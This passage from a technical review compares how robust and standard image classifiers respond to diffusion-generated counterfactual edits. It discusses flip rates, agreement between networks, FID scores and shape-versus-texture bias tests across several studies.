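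Cone projection adds the helper's gradient to the step, but this filter only removes parts of the classifier's own gradient. On ImageNet, the filter improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but lowered the flip rate of a standard ResNet-50 from 98.4% to 83.1%. Some of the lost flips probably relied on faint patterns, though the filter may also have removed useful gradients. It could also hide a real fault in the classifier. If the classifier associates an apple with watermarks and the generator does not, the filter may remove the part of the gradient that would have drawn a watermark.

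Sobieski and colleagues decide in advance which region an edit may change. Their method scores each pixel's importance to the classifier, adds up the scores within small square cells, and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover 10% to 30% of the image. Users can also draw the region by hand. A generator trained to fill in missing areas then redraws the region, guided by the classifier. The rest of the photograph stays intact, so the classifier's input includes real pixels from the start.

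Sobieski and colleagues also applied the classifier to a predicted clean image, but found that its gradients still changed erratically from step to step. They smoothed the gradients with Adam, an update rule normally used to train networks. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, so parts that keep changing sign cancel out and parts that persist accumulate. It then divides each part of the average by that part's typical recent size. The researchers also divided every gradient by the length of the first one, which kept the early steps from being too large.

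For edits between zebras and sorrels, their method reached an FID of 13.0 or lower, compared with 33.1 for DVCE, partly because it copies most of each picture from a real photograph. Enlarging the edited region from 20% to 30% of the image, with the other settings unchanged, raised FID from 9.5 to 13.0.

The fixed region helps with interpretation. If only a bird's head has changed, something in the head must have caused the new prediction. But the cause could be a faint pattern in the feathers rather than their visible colour, so the region shows only where the cause is.

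Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also choose a region from an importance map and set the classifier's gradient to zero outside it. They prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one. This holds because pruning only sets some entries to zero, so the inner product of the two gradients equals the squared length of the pruned one, which is positive unless every entry is zero. A small enough step therefore still raises the target's probability, but each step raises it less, so the attack needs more steps.

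### Which model's features the edit shows

Luu and colleagues avoid robust helpers because viewers may credit the standard classifier with features that the helper supplied. Farid and colleagues also found that the helper confounded DVCE's edits. The two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. The step (0.866, 0.5) mostly follows the standard classifier, but if the diffusion model then removes the faint pattern, only the stripes remain, and they came entirely from the helper. A successful flip does not show that the standard classifier responds to the stripes, because guidance continues into the last steps and may leave a faint pattern that no later step removes.

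*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* partially tests this by editing two photographs for three standard classifiers, using three different robust helpers: a ResNet-50 and two transformers. Changing the helper altered the edits about as little as changing the random noise did, so for those two photographs, at least, the edits did not depend strongly on one particular helper. It is still quite possible that all three helpers supplied the same features, because all had been fine-tuned against the same three kinds of attack.

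The Granny Smith edits are better evidence that the standard classifier affects the result. DVCE added the watermark-like text when it edited images for the robust ResNet-50 alone, but not when the same ResNet-50 served as the helper for standard Swin and ConvNeXt models. The helper alone therefore did not determine the edits. It remains unclear whether the standard models rely on the features that did appear.

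A generator can also add content, so the problem remains even without the helper. DVCE's diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet photographs, but one version of Farid and colleagues' method and the later DiG-IN method both use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a far larger collection of captioned images from the web. Such a generator may draw a plausible background or body shape that was absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier might respond to one detail while the generator fills in the rest, and a viewer cannot tell which detail the classifier responded to. Farid and colleagues warn that biases in the generator could make the explanations misleading.

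Whether and how the generator receives the target class matters here. DVCE's generator never receives it. Farid and colleagues use the target class only to choose which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep. Luu and colleagues give the generator a text description of the target class while it redraws the region, so it would tend to draw that class even without the classifier. Their method does not use the robust helper, but the same objection applies to its edits.

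New photographs can avoid this problem because neither a helper nor a generator has altered them. After ACE's edits suggested that a face classifier associated frowning with age, Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed from young to old. Farid and colleagues took images that a standard ResNet-50 had misclassified and edited them towards the correct class. The edits suggested that the model missed young bald eagles because their heads had not yet turned white. It misclassified 88% of 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the web. These tests are small, and the eagle test had no matching set of adult birds, but they show that edits made using standard classifiers can help identify real visible causes of their predictions.

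DVCE uses cone projection for standard classifiers but not for robust ones, which also makes the two harder to compare. If both sets of edits show spots on a cheetah, the robust classifier's own gradient guided one set, while a separate robust model helped guide the other. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the two classifiers use the same features.

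## How often robust and standard classifiers flip under realistic edits

If an editing method could rule out faint patterns completely, robust and standard classifiers would flip about equally often under the pure geometric view. Under the feature view, a robust classifier would flip more often because it relies more on what has visibly changed. It would flip less often if adversarial training makes networks ignore real differences.

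Measured flip rates have not settled how often robust and standard classifiers flip under realistic edits, because the rates change with the editing method and the methods tested so far do not filter out faint patterns. A more consistent difference is that other classifiers assign the target class much more often to edits made for a robust model than to edits made for a standard one.

### Seven classifiers and one editing method

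Väth and colleagues applied the diffusion method DVCE to seven ImageNet classifiers. They edited 300 validation photographs, all 50 from each of six classes (cheetah, Chesapeake Bay retriever, mashed potato, coral reef, alp and burrito), towards each of 11 target classes. For every source class, one target was well chosen, such as leopard for cheetah or carbonara for mashed potato. Most of the others were distant, such as volcano or pizza for cheetah.

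Each edit came in four variants. Cone projection, which mixes in the gradient of a robust helper, was either on or off, and the classifier received either the predicted clean image or the noisy one. This made 13,200 edits per classifier and 92,400 overall.

The table gives the flip rates. The "usual setting" uses well-chosen targets, cone projection and the predicted clean image, and each later column changes one of those three choices.

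| Classifier | Accuracy | Usual setting | No cone projection | Noisy input | Distant targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| AlexNet | 63.3% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 96% |
| U-Net encoder, trained on noisy images | not reported | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 87.8% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 72% |
| Swin-L | 87.3% | 90% | 71% | 35% | 55% |
| SimCLR | 74.2% | 45% | 57% | 0% | 53% |
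| Untrained AlexNet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the usual setting, the robust model flipped less often than AlexNet, ConvNeXt and Swin. But the gap to Swin was only six points, and both models' flip rates had a standard deviation of eight to ten points across source classes.

The ranking of models by flip rate depended on the setting. Without cone projection, the robust model flipped about as often as ConvNeXt and much more often than Swin. Cone projection could help flip only the other models, because the helper model was the robust ResNet-50 itself, and projecting its gradient onto its own cone changes nothing. With distant targets, Swin again flipped less often than the robust model, while ConvNeXt flipped slightly more often. AlexNet flipped more often than the robust model in every setting.

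Noisy input made the largest difference. ConvNeXt and Swin were trained on clean photographs, and their flip rates fell by more than half when they had to guide the edit from noisy ones. The robust model's flip rate stayed at 84%. It was trained on adversarially altered images, which evidently protects it against random noise too, although Väth and colleagues attribute the steady rate to training on noisy images. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) regard the need for a classifier that works on noisy images as a source of fragility, and build the classifier into the generator instead.

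The models also differed in how they failed to flip to the target class. The robust model kept the original class in 7% of all edits and moved to a third class in about 9%. SimCLR hardly ever kept the original class, and more than half of its edits ended in a third class. Väth and colleagues edited every photograph, including any that the classifier had already misclassified. A weak classifier could therefore be credited with a few flips that the edit did not cause, for example if it had already mistaken a cheetah for a leopard.

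### Whether other classifiers agree

For each set of edits, Väth and colleagues also measured how often the other trained classifiers, apart from SimCLR, chose the target class. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement for well-chosen targets and the average LPIPS distance from the original photograph.

| Edits made for | Agreement, cone projection | Agreement, no cone projection | LPIPS, cone projection | LPIPS, no cone projection |
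|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 66–76% | 65–76% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet | 32–43% | 3–10% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| U-Net encoder | 36–57% | 5–30% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 28–54% | 1–20% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Swin-L | 30–64% | 1–28% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SimCLR | 7–20% | 1–3% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Untrained AlexNet | 14–23% | 0–4% | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The robust model ranks first in both settings and also with distant targets, where agreement was 45% to 54% for its edits and 12% to 30% for edits made for AlexNet, ConvNeXt and Swin. The gap is widest without cone projection, when each classifier guides the edit alone. In that case, ConvNeXt's prediction flipped in 83% of cases, but Swin assigned the target class to only 20% of the same images. Most of ConvNeXt's flips are therefore probably adversarial examples, even though a diffusion model produced the images.

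The edits show that changing features that do not really matter to the class is enough to change a classifier's answer. Väth and colleagues conclude that most of the classifiers rely on such features. This goes a little too far, because a classifier may also use visible features that the search did not have to alter.

Agreement between networks is an imperfect test too. None of the networks that judged the robust model's edits was adversarially trained, so they may be easier to fool than the robust network that helped judge the other models' edits. Using the same judge for all the edits removes this problem, and the gap remains. Without cone projection, AlexNet chose the target class for 72% of the robust model's edits, 11% of Swin's and 6% of ConvNeXt's. All the judging networks were also trained on ImageNet and share some of its biases, so several might classify an image as an apple because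 an edit added a watermark.

The LPIPS figures probably understate how much more the robust model's edits changed the picture. Adding noise to a photograph and then removing it alters the image even when the classifier contributes nothing useful. The untrained network's score of 0.22 without cone projection is a rough estimate of this baseline. ConvNeXt and Swin are barely above it at 0.25, while the robust model is at 0.38. Although LPIPS distances do not simply add up, most of the measured change in the ConvNeXt and Swin edits may have come from the diffusion process.

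### Edits for a network that has learned nothing

Väth and colleagues expected no meaningful changes when they edited images for an AlexNet with random weights. The AlexNet never chose the target class, but the trained classifiers chose it for 14% to 23% of the images edited with cone projection and at most 4% of those edited without it. Nearly all of the recognisable content therefore came from the robust helper classifier that cone projection uses.

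The geometry of the cone explains how this can happen. Pixel space has so many dimensions that a random network's gradient is likely to be almost perpendicular to the helper's. As in the earlier example with perpendicular gradients, each step then has a component of 0.5 along the helper's gradient. The rest of the step is meaningless here, and the diffusion model can remove much of it as noise, which leaves an edit guided by the helper at about half strength.

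Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edit that does not flip the classifier under study. This would remove every edit made for the untrained network, but it would not help with a trained network such as Swin, where a faint pattern can cause the flip while the helper supplies the visible features.

For standard models, the results without cone projection are therefore the better guide to the model itself.

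### Differences among the standard models

The comparison has no standard ResNet-50, so differences in size, architecture, accuracy and training data could also affect the results. The Swin and ConvNeXt models had probably seen far more images and categories, because published versions with accuracies above 87% were first trained on ImageNet-22K, a collection of about 14 million photographs.

AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, helps to separate the effect of accuracy from that of robustness. It is only about five points more accurate than the robust model, yet without cone projection other networks agreed with just 3% to 10% of its edits, so low accuracy alone evidently does not produce recognisable edits. AlexNet also flipped in 96% of cases with distant targets, which suggests that small changes that affect few other networks can easily flip its classification.

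AlexNet lost only eight points on noisy images. Väth and colleagues suggest that its low capacity forced it to learn only a few features that separate the classes, and that these happened to withstand noise. AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters as the robust ResNet-50, so any limit on its capacity would have to come from its shallow design rather than its size. A network that copes with random noise can still be very easy to flip with a computed pattern.

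The U-Net encoder, which learned to classify images at various noise levels so that it could guide a diffusion model, is an intermediate case. Without cone projection, ConvNeXt chose the target class for 30% of the encoder's edits, compared with 8% of AlexNet's. Randomized smoothing experiments by Kaur and colleagues had already suggested that noise can give a classifier more recognisable gradients without adversarial training. The effect also appeared here, but it was much weaker than that of adversarial training, since ConvNeXt chose the target class for 69% of the robust model's edits.

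ConvNeXt and Swin agreed with each other more than with any other classifier. Without cone projection, Swin chose the target class for 20% of ConvNeXt's edits, and ConvNeXt did so for 28% of Swin's. No other classifier chose it for more than 11% of either network's edits. ConvNeXt is convolutional and Swin is a transformer, so the overlap may come from similar training data and accuracy. The shared edits could contain faint patterns that both networks had learned, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer would predict, or small visible changes that weaker networks don't detect.

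SimCLR learned its features without labels, by matching altered versions of the same photograph. Väth and colleagues think its features are poorly suited to guiding edits between classes because it did not learn them for that task. Removing the robust helper raised its flip rate from 45% to 57%, so the two networks' gradients may often have conflicted. But agreement fell to between 1% and 3%, little better than for the untrained network. SimCLR's low flip rate is therefore not evidence of robustness or better visual concepts.

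### A robust model on CIFAR-10

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, tested a robust classifier with a different kind of generator. Their method trains a network to move images directly from one class to another:

1. Choose a source and a target class, and take images that the classifier assigns to each.
2. Pair each source image x₀ with the most similar target image x₁, using an autoencoder to measure similarity.
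3. Mix the two images in a random proportion, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and train the network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from xₜ, t and the two class labels.
4. Add a second loss, with a weight of 0.1, that rewards directions which lead the classifier under study to answer with the target class.

The method edits a new image by following the predicted direction in 40 small steps. It uses the classifier's gradient only during training, so it doesn't need a robust helper model.

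| Classifier | Accuracy | Flip rate | FID to real target-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RepVGG-A2 | 94.8% | 100% | 62.5 |
| The same network without its usual input scaling | 86.3% | 100% | 64.0 |
| Robust PreActResNet-18 | 87.5% | 83.5% | 55.7 |

The robust model flipped less often, but its edits were statistically closer to real pictures of the target class. The model in the middle row has almost the same accuracy as the robust model and still flipped every time, which helps rule out accuracy as the reason for the lower flip rate. Architecture could still explain it, because RepVGG-A2 and PreActResNet-18 are different convolutional networks and the comparison includes no standard PreActResNet-18.

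Sevellec and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes the small directions that the second loss would otherwise exploit, so some edits fail and the rest need a large, genuine change. The failed 16.5% count towards the FID score and probably make it worse, since the classifier still assigns them to the source class. Neither people nor a second classifier checked what the successful edits showed.

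Much of the class change comes from the generator, which receives the target label. Without the second loss, 68.9% of edits still flipped the standard classifier, so the robust model's own gradients may not have produced most of the change behind its 83.5% flip rate. The final flip rate was 100%, but the standard classifier's prediction usually changed early on the path from source to target, when the image had changed little. The remaining steps mainly made the image more plausible.

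### Why the two FID results disagree

In Väth and colleagues' experiment, the robust model had a worse FID (1.87) than the standard models trained with labels (0.80 for ConvNeXt, 0.94 for Swin and 1.16 for AlexNet). The two studies appear to conflict mainly because Sevellec and colleagues compared the edited images with real images of the target class, whereas Väth and colleagues compared them with the original, unedited photographs.

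If an edit successfully turns cheetahs into leopards, the edited images' distance from real leopards should fall and their distance from the original cheetahs should rise. An invisible edit keeps the distance from the cheetahs low. Väth and colleagues treat their score as a measure of realism in the target class, but its formula penalises a successful change of class.

Sevellec and colleagues also reported the distance from the source class, on which the robust model was slightly worse (119.9 compared with 117.0). The two studies' results therefore agree when the measure is the same. Some of the difference on ImageNet may still come from artefacts, since participants in DVCE's user study judged only about a third of the edits made with the robust ResNet-50 to be realistic.

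### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

A retinal study comes closest to a matched comparison. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, trained standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The robust version used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities. For each image x with label y, it minimises

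−log p(y | x) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(· | x′) ‖ p(· | x) )

where x′ lies within the perturbation budget, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β was 6. Accuracy on the two-class task was 92.4% for the standard network and 90.0% for the robust one.

Both networks guided the same diffusion model. When the target was "diseased", the standard network left healthy retinas almost unchanged, with few or barely noticeable lesions, while the robust network added clear, realistic ones. When the target was "healthy", both removed existing lesions about equally well. Ilanchezian and colleagues consider removing disease the easier task for a diffusion model. A standard classifier's weak guidance may be enough for changes the generator can make easily, but not for edits that have to create something new.

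The two networks also differed in their starting weights. The standard network started from ordinary ImageNet weights and the robust one from robust ImageNet weights. Much of the difference in results may come from this, because the ℓ2 budget used on the retinal photographs was only 0.01, less than a hundredth of a brightness level per pixel value if spread evenly. The study also trained a better-matched pair of standard and robust ResNet-50s from random weights on cross-sectional retinal scans, but it compared standard and robust guidance only on the photographs.

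The results are example images, with no separate flip rates for the two networks. The study gives failure rates only for edits made with cone projection, and these depend strongly on how hard the method pulls the image back towards the original. When editing from diseased to healthy, 27.0% of edits failed to flip the classifier's prediction with a strong pull and 6.0% with a weaker one. From healthy to diseased, the corresponding failure rates were 4.1% and 0%.

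*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* uses the same kind of pull, so the strength of that pull could also affect the ImageNet flip rates. If a fixed setting allows enough change for ConvNeXt but too little for some of the robust model's edits, the robust model will seem harder to flip. A fair comparison would measure how flip rates rise as the permitted change increases.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) reports that face classifiers trained on realistic counterfactual images flipped much less often under such edits than ordinary classifiers did, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered faces. This suggests that training on realistic edits reduces flips under those edits more directly than adversarial training within a pixel budget, though the comparison was with ordinary classifiers. The choice of edits also affected the flip rate, which rose from 62.0% to 72.1% for an age classifier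 when the method could change beards as well as five other attributes.

### Flips that carry over to a retrained network

Some recent studies count a flip only if a second network also changes its answer. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained a new network to imitate the classifier under study, starting from different random weights. They checked how many successful edits also flipped the new network. The table shows their results for a standard ResNet-18 that detects smiles, trained on photographs in which an artificial copyright tag often appeared with one of the two answers. The last column is the product of the first two.

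| Editing method | Flip rate | Share of flips that carried over | Edits that flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% |

DiME flipped the classifier more than twice as often as ACE, but fewer of its edits flipped both networks. All four methods use a diffusion model, so using one does not guarantee that an edit that flips one classifier will also flip a close copy of it.

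Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, report the combined figure as the non-adversarial flip rate. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, define it as

(1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(x̃ᵢ) = t ] · 1[ g(x̃ᵢ) = t ]

where x̃ᵢ is the best edit of photograph i, t is the target class, f is the classifier under study, g is the separately trained copy, and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

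The non-adversarial flip rate can include adversarial edits, as Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge, because an adversarial pattern that fools both networks passes the test. Ilyas and colleagues showed why networks trained on similar data may share such patterns. In an experiment on hair colour, SCE had a non-adversarial flip rate of 96.5%, although many of its edits put masks or odd textures on faces. The newer method, DiDAE, reached only 58.9%, but retraining the classifier on DiDAE's edits removed 35.5% of the classifier's remaining error on a balanced test set, compared with 23.4% for SCE's.

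The team prefers the second test, retraining on balanced data, because they assume a classifier should learn nothing from an edit without real meaning. This is questionable in general, since the networks in the fixed-rule experiment learned to classify photographs from faint perturbations. Retraining is still a stricter test than counting flips.

These three studies applied the measure to standard classifiers only, but Väth and colleagues' averages set limits on a similar figure for robust and standard models on ImageNet. When edits were made without cone projection and Swin was the second classifier, the robust model flipped in 84% of cases and Swin chose the target in 65%, so at least 49% of the edits must have flipped both (84 + 65 − 100). For ConvNeXt's edits, the figure cannot exceed 20%, the rate at which Swin chose the target. The robust model therefore has a large advantage on this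 combined measure, even though the raw flip rates were almost equal.

### From flip rates to features

Two classifiers with identical features can have different flip rates. Suppose they differ only in a constant that the last layer adds to the target class's score. For some photograph, the original class leads the target class by 5 in one classifier and by 3 in the other. An edit that cuts the lead by 4 in both flips only the second classifier's prediction.

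Flip rates also depend on how easily the search can find a suitable edit. SCE trains a smoothed copy of the classifier, partly on adversarial examples, and follows that copy's gradient. On an artificial dataset of grey squares, removing this smoothing lowered SCE's flip rate from 100% to 2%. A robust classifier may make the search easier in a similar way, because its gradient leads towards visible changes. But it also needs larger changes before it flips. Its 84% flip rate on ImageNet could result from these two opposing effects.

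The robust model and ConvNeXt without cone projection had nearly equal flip rates, at 84% and 83%. The geometric view predicts equal rates only when both classifiers face realistic edits with the faint patterns removed. The differences in LPIPS and agreement suggest that many of ConvNeXt's edits did not meet this condition, so the near-tie may not support the prediction. In the two-direction example, this would mean that the diffusion model had not confined the edits to u.

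A high flip rate also doesn't show that a robust model responds to all the differences that people notice. The editing method searches for changes that affect the robust model's output, so it will tend to miss those that don't. Edits made for other networks are more informative. With cone projection, the robust model assigned the target class to 28% of the edits made for ConvNeXt, while the other classifiers did so for 36% to 54%. The robust model may have failed to detect real changes, been less sensitive to faint patterns that misled the others, or made more mistakes because of its low accuracy.

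The high agreement on the robust model's edits is better evidence about its features, because it shows that edits which change the robust model's prediction usually change other networks' predictions too. The feature view and the geometric view both predict this. An experiment to separate them would need standard and robust versions of one architecture, such as Madry Lab's published ResNet-50 checkpoints, which were trained with a range of perturbation budgets. It would also need edits that contain only visible changes, made by a generator that uses neither classifier's gradient, and people to check whether the class had changed.

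## Which visual features separate the models: shape, texture and background

Robust networks depend less on fine texture than standard networks of the same architecture. Researchers often call this a shape bias, but robust networks are no better at recognising an object from its outline alone, and many depend more on the background. The two kinds of network seem to use many of the same features but weight them differently.

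### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, compared classifiers by searching for realistic images that one assigns to a class and the other does not. If f and g are the classifiers and y is the class, the search looks for the image x that maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

The image comes from Stable Diffusion, and the search never edits its pixels directly. The sampler adds no randomness of its own, so the output depends only on the starting noise and the text inputs at each denoising step. The search adjusts those instead:

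1. Generate an image from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of" the class, in 25 denoising steps.
2. Cut 16 random crops from the image, add a little noise to each, and average the objective over them.
3. Trace the gradient back through the whole generation process to the starting noise and the text inputs.
4. Adjust these and generate the image again, for 15 rounds in total.

The crops and the noise discourage faint patterns, which would have to work on every altered copy.

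Augustin and colleagues compared a standard and a robust version of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, by searching for image changes that raised one network's confidence and lowered the other's. Both networks usually classified the starting images correctly. When the changes raised the robust network's confidence, the objects kept their shapes but their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like, and the standard network's confidence fell to zero. When the changes raised the standard network's confidence instead, the images gained richer textures and the shapes changed considerably.

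The two networks share an architecture, so the comparison is cleaner than most, but the evidence is a set of example images. Editing an image to lower the standard network's confidence is also an attack on that network, so a faint pattern that survived the crops and noise could have caused part of the drop. Testing another standard network on the same images would be a simple check.

Two standard networks, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, also disagreed. The search produced empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt classified as "goblet" and ViT as "red wine". In the robust comparison, the models disagreed about surface texture in class after class.

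The method found a different kind of error in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training ("zero-shot") by comparing it with the category names. In a comparison with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then searched a large web collection for real photographs of the same things and found many that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors. The waffle error was less specific to CLIP, since some real waffles also misled ConvNeXt.

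CLIP also makes the bridge error on ImageNet, where it classified 14% of the validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When Augustin and colleagues edited some of these photographs until CLIP classified them as viaducts, the shape of the arches changed. Their method doesn't need a robust model to help with the edits, and participants in a user study judged 76.0% of its ImageNet edits realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. But, as in Luu and colleagues' method, the generator receives the name of the target class, so some of the features may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

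### Shape against texture

The cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe its design. A style-transfer method makes 1,280 pictures in 16 broad categories, using 160 images for the shapes and 48 for the textures. The score is

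shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) reports scores for several ResNet-34s trained in different ways. People score 0.959 on the same test. The paper also gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on images without colour or texture. Of these altered images, the sketches come from a separate dataset and the rest are converted photographs.

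| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | Greyscale | Sketches | Black and white only | Edges | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.212 | 73.9% | 62.5% | 23.7% | 41.4% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.572 | 66.0% | 49.5% | 21.3% | 29.8% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Random noise | 0.258 | 74.4% | 63.3% | 25.4% | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Photographs plus stylised copies | 0.428 | 72.2% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 51.6% | 25.8% | 5.4% |

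The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias of the four, yet it does no better than the standard network on any of the images that preserve only shape. Its lower general accuracy explains some of this, since both networks keep 32% of their ordinary accuracy on sketches. But the adversarially trained network keeps less of its accuracy than the standard one on black-and-white images (45% versus 56%) and edge drawings (7% versus 15%).

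The robust network also depends more on colour. It loses 16.5 points on greyscale photographs, compared with about 11.5 for the standard network, and it loses more when the hues change. Kihara and colleagues suggest that a network unable to use fine texture depends more on the remaining colour.

Differences in the training recipes are another possible explanation. The adversarially trained network was trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 120, and without a standard set of random image changes, several of which alter colour and contrast. Omitting these changes could explain part of the colour result and part of the poor accuracy on black-and-white images.

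### What a cue-conflict score leaves out

Shape bias can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. Suppose a network classifies 16 of 100 pictures by shape and 60 by texture, for a shape bias of 0.21. If training reduces the texture answers to 12 and leaves the shape answers at 16, the shape bias rises to 0.57. These invented numbers almost exactly match the difference between the standard and adversarially trained ResNet-34s.

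Kim and colleagues make this objection and two others. One is that the test restricts the network's answer to a small set of categories, even if its unrestricted prediction lies outside them. When all ImageNet categories are allowed, convolutional networks predict the shape's class for an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture's class for 21%. Restricting the categories raises these figures to 20% and 30%.

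The other objection is that the pictures are often hard to interpret. In a study with 88 participants, agreement was 0.73 about the shapes but only 0.29 about the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. For each kind of cue, a network's sensitivity is

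(1/N) · Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where rᵢ is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its categories for image i. A correct answer counts 1, a second place counts 1/2, and so on. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

Kim and colleagues gave both tests to 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s. On cue-conflict pictures, the networks preferred shape much more strongly than a standard ResNet-50 did (p = 0.00005). On REFINED-BIAS, the difference was not significant (p = 0.49), and adversarial training did not increase sensitivity to either cue.

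This supports the suspicion that cue-conflict scores exaggerate how well robust networks recognise shape, as do the shape-only results for ResNet-34. It does not show that robust and standard networks use texture equally. Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to favour neither cue and counted the match with this expectation as evidence for their test, so the same result cannot also confirm the expectation. The result may also depend on the textures tested. Classes such as brain coral and honeycomb have coarse, high-contrast patterns that small pixel changes cannot erase, so a robust network could recognise them and still ignore fine fur or feathers.

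### Whether blurring explains the shape preference

Fine texture consists of high spatial frequencies, meaning brightness changes over a few pixels. Blurring acts as a low-pass filter, removing these and keeping the lower frequencies. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) blurred the test images without changing the networks. The shape bias of a large CLIP model rose from 0.60 to 0.96, and its accuracy on a set of distorted images fell from 78% to 72%. Both new values match people's.

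Wolff and colleagues were trying to explain why Imagen, an image generator, reaches a shape bias of 0.99 when used as a classifier. Imagen first shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking CLIP's images in the same way raised CLIP's shape bias to 0.91. The shrinking may therefore explain part of Imagen's high score, though other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made it more like people.

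A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape preference of 0.8 on blurred images without retraining, well above the adversarially trained ResNet-34's 0.572. Blurring is therefore enough to produce a shape preference as large as a robust network's. The blurring experiments did not include adversarially trained networks, so they do not show whether robust networks prefer shape for the same reason.

The ResNet-34 results suggest that this is a large part of the explanation. When Kihara and colleagues added noise at the highest frequencies, the standard network lost 29.6 points of accuracy and the adversarially trained one lost 1.5. The network trained with random noise lost 16.2 points, and the one trained with stylised images lost 10.3. Among these four networks, those that lost less accuracy had a higher shape bias.

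One other network, which learned partly from a second network trained on edge drawings, doesn't fit this pattern. It lost more points than the standard network under high-frequency noise (35.5) but had a higher shape bias (0.270). A network can therefore acquire some shape preference without becoming less sensitive to fine detail.

Shape preference does not make a network robust. The network trained with stylised images has twice the shape bias of the standard one, but it scores only 6.5 on a summary measure for attacks of up to 1/255. The standard network scores 6.2 and the adversarially trained one scores 24.1. Stylised training replaces the textures without training the network against computed perturbations.

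A direct test would be to blur the cue-conflict pictures and show them to a standard and a robust version of one network. If insensitivity to fine detail is the whole explanation, blurring should raise the standard network's score much more than the robust network's, and enough blurring should close the gap. The smooth surfaces that DiG-IN produced also fit this explanation, since a network that ignores fine detail would be little affected by smoothing a surface.

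### Edits that should not change the answer

The tests so far change what an object looks like. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead changed an object's surroundings, size, position or orientation, none of which should affect the classifier's answer. They applied 11 changes to each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs from 373 animal classes.

For the background edits, a diffusion model redraws everything outside the animal's outline. Guidance makes a background busier or plainer by raising or lowering the total strength of its spatial frequencies. For the other edits, a program cuts out the animal, fills the gap and pastes the animal back at a new size, position or angle, and the diffusion model blends it into the scene. One of the 11 changes is a control that adds noise and removes it without guidance, which lowered the standard ResNet-50's score by only 2.0 points.

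Busier backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23 points across the models tested. The table compares two ResNet-50s, and its average covers the ten edits other than the control.

| Edit | Loss, standard | Loss, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer background | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Background made to mislead a classifier | 29.9 | 37.9 |
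| Animal reduced to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 25.5 |
| Small animal in a random position | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Animal rotated | 25.1 | 32.0 |
| Average of ten edits | 15.7 | 19.0 |

The robust network lost more accuracy than the standard one on most edits, even though it started lower (82.0% compared with 92.7%). The two lost almost the same amount with the busier background. Most of the loss from the position edit comes from size, because that edit moves animals already reduced to 5% of the picture. Moving them lowered accuracy by only about 5 more points for the standard network and 7 for the robust one.

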